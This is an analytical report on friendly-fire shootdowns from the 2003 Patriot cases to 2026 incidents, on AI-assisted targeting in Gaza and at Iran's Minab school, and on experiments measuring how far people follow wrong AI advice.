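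In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Samson disputed the Army's perfect record by pointing out that its own report had counted 23 Iraqi missile launches. But crews do not need to shoot at missiles that will land in the desert or the sea, and by early April they had let four such missiles go, according to FlightGlobal. Her count is a good reason not to say that Patriot stopped every Iraqi missile, though it does not show that Patriot missed any that crews fired at. The nine interceptions are also weak evidence of how Patriot would perform against harder targets, because the Iraqi missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight.

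The record on friendly aircraft looks excellent or terrible depending on what one divides by. Patriots shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, which is

41,000 ÷ 2 = 20,500

or one mistaken shootdown for every 20,500 flights. Hawley divides the same two mistakes by the number of times that American crews engaged a target, which was nine missiles and two aircraft:

2 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.18

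This means that 18% of engagements were against friendly aircraft. The two figures differ because real threats were so rare. There were about 4,600 friendly flights for each enemy missile (the Defense Science Board puts the ratio at 4,000 to 1). With only nine real targets, even one mistaken shootdown would have made 10% of engagements mistakes. To bring the expected share below 5%, Patriot would have needed fewer than one mistaken shootdown per 86,000 flights, about a quarter of its actual rate.

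Neither figure is precise. Many of the 41,000 flights probably never came within range of a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500. Two events are also too few to estimate a rate closely. By a standard statistical calculation, they are consistent with a true rate between about one in 6,000 and one in 170,000.

The 18% may be too low, because it leaves out shots at false tracks. If a battery did fire at a false track on the day the Tornado was shot down, at least three of 12 engagements, or 25%, were mistakes. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests that crews fired more than 11 times, although some of those volleys may have been second shots at the same target.

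The successes do not show that the losses were unavoidable. Any of three changes might have saved the Tornado without weakening Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles: narrowing the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, loading the Mode 1 codes, or planning a different route home.

In the F/A-18 case, protecting aircraft conflicted with stopping missiles, because waiting to check a track can be fatal if it is a real missile. On 20 March, a Patriot battery shot down an Iraqi missile over Kuwait, and Army commanders credited it with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. One soldier in a control shelter told Riggs that he had wondered at first whether the missile was real. If his crew had taken too long to decide, they might have failed to stop it.

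After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Crews then had to get permission for each shot, and ballistic missiles often arrived too quickly for them to do so. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more missiles in the campaign, and luckily they faced no more Iraqi ballistic missiles.

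## What changed after 2003, and why have mistaken shootdowns continued?

After the shootdowns of 2003, the U.S. Air Force kept the authority to approve Patriot launches, and the U.S. Army taught its crews to question the computer's labels. These changes addressed only one weapon and one kind of mistake. In the best-documented American case since then, in December 2024, the captain of a Navy cruiser decided to fire at two Navy jets. The equipment that should have identified them as friendly was faulty, and the sailors using it did not know that.

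### What the Army changed

The Air Force's ban on Patriot crews firing without its permission continued after the war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had to authorize every Patriot shot, and that the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions to its own chain of command. A second opinion helps most when it comes from someone with different information, such as flight plans or a radar aircraft's view of the area, neither of which was available to the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado. It helps much less if the second officer sees only the track sent by the battery's computer.

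Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was to accept that the system is sometimes wrong. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 to the training and now show trainees how to query the computer to confirm or refute its classification of a track. But the Army had not made the training much longer. It had mostly added material to old courses rather than adopting the new approaches that specialists recommended. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, the kinds of error seen in 2003 still occurred, particularly when operators faced unscripted events they had not practised.

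Hawley had been warning the Army about this since 1992, and the 2013 annual report from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing, gives his judgement some independent support. The Army updates Patriot's software in numbered builds, and soldiers tested the seventh at White Sands in New Mexico between May 2012 and January 2013. It performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. The testers judged, as they had for the two previous builds, that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. The Army had transferred many of the unit's experienced operators just before the test, so the result may understate the skill of a typical crew. But if Hawley is right about how quickly soldiers move on, inexperienced crews were not unusual.

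Several of DOT&E's older recommendations were still open. One was to fly a target that imitated an anti-radiation missile, to check the Army's computer models of such an attack. A Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for this kind of missile ten years earlier. Another was to test Patriot in exercises with many types of aircraft in the sky, and a third was to launch targets without announcing them. Crews who know a missile is coming have little reason to doubt a missile symbol, so an announced test is weak evidence of how they would treat a false one. The Army may have acted on these recommendations after 2013.

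American and allied forces also replaced Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode that had performed badly in Iraq, with Mode 5. The new mode has stronger encryption and lets an aircraft send its position along with its identity. But it still depends on a reply. If one arrives and the ship or battery fails to display it, the operator sees no reply, just as if the aircraft hadn't sent one.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

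The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on weapons that can fire by themselves, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode fits that definition. The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

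The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person in the loop. It does require realistic testing, trained operators, and understandable controls that show the system's status. Senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use. However, the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks from these approvals. Air-defence weapons, which have the longest record of mistaken shootdowns, can therefore be exempt.

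Hawley doubted that rules of this kind had much effect. Air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users said they met the requirement even when that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

The directive's status is unsettled. In June 2026 President Trump told national-security agencies to adopt AI faster (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, which fell in early September. In July, Tan (2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*)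 argued for updating the existing definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

Another Pentagon document already describes a move towards less human control. The military revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a passage that envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then be on the loop, supervising the system, rather than in the loop, approving each action. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

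In the later cases below, there is no good evidence that a machine selected a target and fired without a person's decision.

| Date | What happened | Who or what fired | Was automation a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2020 | Flight 752 destroyed near Tehran, 176 dead | An Iranian missile operator | Yes, by Iran's account: the unit showed wrong directions |
| 22 December 2024 | One U.S. Navy F/A-18 destroyed and another narrowly missed | USS Gettysburg, on its captain's decision | Established as one cause: faulty identification equipment |
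| 2 March 2026 | Three U.S. F-15Es destroyed over Kuwait | Reportedly one Kuwaiti F/A-18 | Suspected by some, not shown |
| 9 March 2026 | Explosion over homes in Bahrain, 32 injured | Probably an American-operated Patriot | Not shown |
| 4 December 2026 | One U.S. F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz | Another American aircraft | Not shown |

### Flight 752 and the misaligned missile unit

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared its air defences for retaliation, but did not close its airspace to airliners. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv at 6.12 a.m., and within about three minutes a missile exploded beside it. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had fired the missile from a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system, and fired a second about half a minute later. All 176 people on board died. Iran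 at first denied responsibility, then admitted it three days after the shootdown.

The final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, published in March 2021, traced the error to a recent move of the missile unit. A mobile radar measures an object's direction relative to its own vehicle, so the computer needs the vehicle's heading to work out where north is. After the move, the crew got this heading wrong by just over 100 degrees, which rotated everything on the screen by the same amount. The airliner was south-east of the unit and flying north-west, away from the airport, but to the operator it appeared to be in the south-west and flying north-east, towards Tehran.

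The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without an order, although the rules prohibited this when an operator could not reach the centre. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the head of the Guards' aerospace force, said at the time that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. According to the investigation board's timeline, he had longer, but still less than a minute.

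The misalignment explains only part of the mistake. It changed the aircraft's apparent direction but not its speed or height. Flight 752 was climbing, as airliners do after take-off, while a cruise missile normally approaches at low altitude. As with Flight 655 in 1988, the altitude readings were evidence against an attack. The misalignment would also have shifted every other aircraft on the screen, so the operator could have found the fault by comparing any known flight with its published route. But he was alone in a vehicle, expecting an American attack and cut off from his headquarters, which would have made that comparison difficult.

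The reliability of this account depends on Iran, whose civil investigators relied on its military to describe the launch. A Canadian government forensic team, which published *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* in June 2021, had no access to the unit or its crew. The team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, although some of the victims' families believe it was. It concluded that the operator had probably misidentified the aircraft and acted on his own. It blamed his superiors more, finding that their incompetence and recklessness had made his mistake possible and that they had left civilian aircraft flying through an area on alert for missiles.

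If Iran's account is right, this was an automation failure caused by how people had set up the machine. There is no evidence that the Tor's software classified the airliner as a missile or that the unit fired automatically. The rule requiring an outside order, much like the one the Air Force had imposed on Patriot crews, did not prevent the shootdown because one person could still launch without that order.

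### USS Gettysburg and the missing replies

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts from air attack in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December 2024, American aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected. In the early hours of 22 December, local time, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier, because its crew thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles.

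The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation a year later. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the crew of the first jet watched the missile change course towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain could have ordered the ship to cease fire but did not do so for almost five minutes.

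IFF and Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions and sensor data, should have identified the jets. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's IFF had frequent intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, failed to display Mode 5 replies, or did not match replies to the tracks that the ship shared with others. Link 16 had performed poorly for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening, but it came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shooting.

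Other sources of information were also weak. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the system as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

Most of these faults would have been less dangerous if the people on duty had known about them, but nobody had told them that IFF was not working. The investigators attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Some invented figures show how much difference such a belief can make. Suppose that ten friendly jets approach the carrier for every missile, that missiles never send a friendly reply, and that a working IFF system fails to show a jet's reply one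 time in 100. The odds that a silent track is a missile are then

(1 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 0.01) = 10

or 10 to 1 in favour. If a fault hides half of the jets' replies, the odds are

(1 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.2

or 5 to 1 against. The screen looks the same in both cases. A captain who does not know about the fault could be nearly certain of an attack when the track is probably one of his own side's aircraft.

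But the investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to him. They also criticised crew members at several levels for relying too much on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns. The Navy had removed the captain from command in January 2025.

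Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that sailors on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but did not challenge the decision firmly enough. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, from the naval intelligence blog Station HYPO, says that one of the cruiser's operators had correctly identified a jet from its radar emissions. He apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system because of a fault known since 2021. This claim is less certain than the Navy's published findings.

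The crew also had little practice working with the carrier group they were defending. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had not taken part in planning that night's attack on Yemen, and the planners had not sent the air-defence briefing to every unit involved. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's summary, lists the lack of joint training first among the causes and does not mention IFF or Link 16.

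The evidence on fatigue is weaker. According to a news report reposted on Ubirata Online, the investigators said tiredness may have contributed, and Task & Purpose quotes a finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the sailors on watch to understand what was happening. The investigators were more definite about fatigue in a different accident, in which tired sailors on the Truman cut corners when maintaining the cables that stop landing aircraft.

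The Gettysburg's equipment gave wrong or missing outputs, and people relied on it too much. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the main computer's data were correct. There is no evidence that the Gettysburg fired automatically. Because of the redactions, it is less clear whether software or a person first labelled the jets as missiles. Officials told TWZ that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the shootdown.

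The reforms that followed the Patriot shootdowns would not have prevented this one. The Gettysburg had Mode 5 but did not reliably display the replies. A person decided to fire, so requiring a human in the loop would have changed nothing. Kahn and colleagues had argued that the Navy teaches its crews to rely less on automation than the Army does, but that teaching did not prevent this mistake, because the crew had not heard that their equipment was broken.

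### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war between the United States and Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake, and Kuwait accepted responsibility.

Early reports assumed that missiles from the ground had hit the jets. Within days, unnamed sources told reporters that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises two such reports, from the Wall Street Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine, and says that ground-based weapons were no longer the main explanation. According to the Journal's sources, a single fighter may have launched three missiles. Central Command declined to say whether a Kuwaiti aircraft was involved, because the incident was under investigation.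 Its original statement fits either account, since fighters are part of a country's air defences.

The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) adds, from the Journal's source, that an Iranian drone had recently got through Kuwait's defences and killed six American soldiers at a port, and that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the American jets flying towards them. If this is right, an attack they had failed to stop made the defenders quicker to fire, as the attack on the Stark may have done before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655.

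New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) suspected a Patriot and treated the loss as a warning about automated weapons. It gave no evidence that automation had caused the mistake, and the later reports about the F/A-18 make a Patriot less likely. But the article asked a good question, which was whether all three jets could have failed to answer an IFF challenge. If each transponder had, to use an invented figure, a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance of all three failing together would be

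0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. A shared cause is much more likely. The jets might have been carrying the wrong codes, or the Kuwaiti side might have been unable to read their replies. It is also possible that nobody sent a challenge. Nothing made public so far shows which of these happened, so automation remains a suspicion.

### Bahrain and the Strait of Hormuz

A week later, on 9 March, an explosion on the island of Sitra in Bahrain damaged about 60 homes and injured 32 people. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair studied videos and satellite images and concluded, with moderate to high confidence, that a Patriot interceptor from an American-operated battery had passed over the neighbourhood. They think its explosion caused most of the damage. One video shows the interceptor flying low towards the neighbourhood and disappearing behind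 a building, followed 1.3 seconds later by a flash. They calculated that the interceptor was no more than about 240 metres above sea level by then. Nobody found debris from an Iranian drone.

The interceptor may have flown low because it malfunctioned or because it was chasing a drone close to the ground. A video cannot show which mode the battery was in, what its computer had classified or what its crew intended. There is no public evidence that automation was to blame. The incident also differs from the others because nobody is known to have mistaken the homes, or a friendly aircraft, for a target.

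Even less is known about the F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed* reports Central Command's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. The pilot is in good condition and a full investigation is under way. The Pentagon said on the day it announced the finding that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to Los Angeles Times' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after friendly fire by another U.S. aircraft* (2026).

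VietNamNet's *Mỹ xác nhận nguyên nhân máy bay chiến đấu F-16 rơi*, relaying a New York Times report, cites unnamed officials who say investigators are considering whether another F-16 on patrol locked on to the jet by mistake while trying to intercept an Iranian cruise missile. No one has said whether the second pilot's radar, IFF or data link gave wrong information.

### Are mistaken shootdowns becoming more common?

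These cases do not show that crews have become more likely to make a mistake on any given flight. Air defences have been much busier since late 2023 than in most of the years after the invasion of Iraq. By the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, according to Military Times, Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships or aircraft more than 200 times in little over a year. More attacks mean more occasions when crews must identify a friendly aircraft in a hurry, so shootdowns could become more frequent even if the error rate fell. None of the later cases involves an American Patriot crew shooting down a friendly aircraft, which is some evidence that the Army's reforms helped. The strength of that evidence depends on how many friendly aircraft flew within range of a battery that was ready to fire, and nobody has published that number.

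The targets have changed too. In 2003 a speed check could expose a jet that Patriot had labelled as a ballistic missile, but speed is less help in telling jets from anti-ship cruise missiles, many of which fly about as fast. Drones are slower, but fighters have to approach them to shoot them down, which puts friendly aircraft where the defenders expect to see targets. An American official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* said that near-fratricides had been common over the Strait of Hormuz because close to drones and missiles in flight "it's hard to tell what's what". If the official is right, the aircraft lost are a small part of the problem, and a count of near misses would better measure whether identification is improving.

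## What is known about errors in AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran?

No public record shows how many people in Gaza or Iran have died because targeting software made a mistake. For Gaza, unnamed Israeli officers have said that a program called Lavender was wrong about roughly one in ten of the people it marked as militants, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking each one. The Israeli military says its analysts examine every target independently. In Iran, American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab on 28 February 2026. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry blame out-of-date intelligence, hurried planning and too much faith in a system called Maven, but nobody has shown that Maven malfunctioned.

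Lavender, Maven and a second Israeli tool, the Gospel, are decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions and leave the formal decision to a person. That person usually has more time than an air-defence crew. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while an analyst can spend hours finding out who uses a building. But software can suggest targets faster than people can check them, and commanders who want more strikes have a reason to shorten the checks. Mistakes are also harder to discover afterwards than the loss of a friendly jet, because an army that bombs the wrong house may never learn who lived there.

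In this table, "documented" means that a published official finding or statement, or images that anyone can inspect, support the claim.

| Claim | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli analysts use Lavender and the Gospel | Documented | The military says so, but disputes what the tools do |
| About 10% of Lavender's choices were wrong | Unnamed sources | Officers' account of one sample check |
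| Some reviews took about 20 seconds | Unnamed sources | One officer's account of his own work |
| Lavender's errors caused a given number of deaths | Unproven | No public strike records |
| American forces hit the Minab school | Documented | A UN finding, which Washington rejects |
| The school looked civilian years earlier | Documented | Commercial satellite images |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old data | Unnamed sources | Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry |
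| Maven malfunctioned | Unproven | The manufacturer denies it |
| A person knowingly approved the school as a target | Unproven | General statements about human control only |

### How officers say the Israeli tools worked

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, the military attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a member of the military's targeting unit said there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that staff felt judged by how many targets they produced.

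+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender program learned the characteristics of known militants, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a possible target. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said they lowered this threshold on days with too few targets, while their superiors shouted for more. At its longest, Lavender's list had 37,000 names. When the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the program also began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

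Some of these errors could occur in software that worked as its designers intended. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data. A program trained on such examples will search for people who resemble those workers.

The 10% error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Staff examined several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and judged 90% of them correct, and the army then approved the lists for general use. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone would leave the true figure anywhere between about 86% and 93%. There is a larger problem with applying it to the list at its longest. For 90% of those 37,000 people to have been militants, the list would have needed

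37,000 × 0.9 = 33,300

of them. According to +972, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender also looked for members of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, who could make up the difference, but only if the program had found nearly every militant in the territory. The error rate at the lowest threshold was therefore probably higher than 10%.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

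It is unclear how long this practice lasted. The sources said the army began relying on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer said it bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two. Another said the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later.

Death tolls do not show how accurate Lavender was, because they also depend on how many bystander deaths people allowed in a strike. Two of the officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Under such a rule, most of the dead could be civilians even if Lavender had identified every operative correctly. The military says that it weighs the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike.

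### The Israeli military's denial

In an online statement last updated in October 2026, the Israeli military (IDF, 2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests which objects an analyst should research, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

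That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of a military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The military has also changed its description of the Gospel. In November 2023 it said the system used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", but it now says the Gospel cannot generate targets on its own. These earlier statements support the officers' account of what the tools do, but do not show how carefully anyone checked the results.

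On that question, the military mainly describes its rules, and the officers describe how they worked. Both accounts could be accurate if commanders relaxed the rules or officers ignored them. The two sides also agree on more than the denials suggest. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

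A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, supports parts of both accounts. It describes about 300 soldiers working around the clock, many of them vetting recommendations from the two systems. Each check took between three minutes and five hours. But two people said that at the start of the war the army cut the evidence it required for a Lavender suggestion from two pieces of human intelligence to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that staff at times had to confirm only that the target was male.

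*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a paper mainly about how far cadets trust algorithms, cites the Post's investigation in calling early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". The investigation suggests that 20-second reviews were not the norm, but it does not refute B., because checking only the target's sex could easily take 20 seconds.

The Post also found that analysts could open a recommendation to see the information behind it, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a conclusion came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew which it was. A commander could therefore mistake several findings from the same software for independent evidence, a risk that the captain of the Vincennes also faced.

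### How volume shortens each review

The time available for each review is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of recommendations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of the 300 soldiers do nothing but review targets, for eight hours a day each. Together they have

30 × 8 × 60 = 14,400 minutes

a day.

| Recommendations a day | Minutes for each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 144 |
| 430 | 33 |
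| 1,000 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 3 |

If a proper check takes an hour, the team can complete 240 a day. If it receives 1,000 recommendations a day, it can check about a quarter of them properly and hold back the rest, or spend 14 minutes on each. Commanders who want 1,000 targets will prefer the second option, and the files will show that a person reviewed every target.

However, the number of recommendations does not explain why B. spent only 20 seconds on each. The same team would have needed to receive 43,200 in a single day to be that rushed, more than Lavender's whole list at its longest. B. said that he did dozens of these checks a day, and 50 would have taken him about 17 minutes. Another officer said that the army did not want to spend time and manpower on junior militants, which is a more likely reason. If so, extra reviewers would have made little difference unless the army had also required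 them to look at more evidence.

### The school at Minab

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. They planned the attack with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Kahn and colleagues write that before the Iran war, an Army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. Many of those 2,000 people presumably moved and sorted information, so cutting their jobs may not have removed much judgement, but it left fewer people who might notice that something was wrong.

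Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on that first day, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which quotes unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Pentagon had still not published that inquiry on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

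In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which would rule out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

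Out-of-date intelligence is the best-supported cause of the Minab school strike. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. Officials told Bloomberg that an analyst had noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. In March, The New York Times (2026) and Reuters (2026) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that old targeting data might be to blame. Later, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These outlets may have spoken to some of the same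 people.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, in which the school did not appear. But images from 2019 should have shown its walls and playground. Either the images were older, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it.

The UN mission's account also differs on the reason for the strike. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that American forces relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, an old database entry was only part of the reason for the strike, and someone had looked at the location recently enough to connect it with a commander.

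The site went into Maven with its wrong label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The output was wrong, but Maven may have processed the data as Palantir intended. Some staff at U.S. Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that Maven's earlier checks were more limited, but it does not prove that the new ones would have caught this error.

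Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people make the final decision about what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final call at Minab. Neither statement shows who approved the target or what that person looked at. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours, and that no civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of such specialists from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve the team. It is uncertain whether a specialist would have spotted the school, but looking for civilians near a target was part of the job.

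### What the closed records would settle

Maven's logs from February could show whether the system displayed any warning about the age of the data, and whether the people who approved the target opened a recent image. If they saw the playground and approved the strike anyway, the main failure was human, but if the screen showed them only a label and a rank, the design of the process deserves more of the blame.

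The most useful records on Lavender would be the original sample check, the thresholds in force each day, and the time officers spent on each file. Investigators could then compare the people on the list with those who died. They would also need an error rate for targets that analysts found without the software. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and the IDF says its tools reduce mistakes. Either claim could be right, but neither B. nor the IDF has published a comparison of targeting with and without the software. In August 2021, before the Pentagon had made Maven central to its operations, American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians.

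The public cases are also unrepresentative. Minab drew reporters and UN investigators because the building was a school full of children. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would have attracted much less attention, so there may have been more errors among the 1,000 or more targets of that first day than are publicly known.

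## Do people trust machines too much when they are tested?

In experiments, people often follow a machine's wrong advice, but how often depends heavily on the set-up. Military cadets who had already identified an aircraft rarely switched to an AI system's wrong answer. Students busy with a flight simulation followed an automated aid's wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Researchers can measure this directly in experiments because they know which advice was wrong, but they can't do so from the public record from Gaza and Iran.

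### Cadets compared with the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, offering a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points for finishing the survey. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. All were 25 or under and had some university education.

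Each person decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They compared three features with a guide: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In the five easier rounds, people could still make out all three features, but in the harder ones, one feature was completely hidden.

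After answering, people usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it, and the advice was right or wrong at random. These variations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
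| Changed their answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how easily people gave in to wrong advice, because about half the AI advice in those rounds was right and could not cause this error. The adjusted estimates count only rounds with wrong advice, but they are still somewhat low because that advice sometimes matched a wrong first answer, which gave the person no reason to switch. The rates of changing an answer are less certain, because the paper's summary tables give 14% and 23% while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, with no explanation. In both sets of figures, cadets switched about 60% as often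 as the public.

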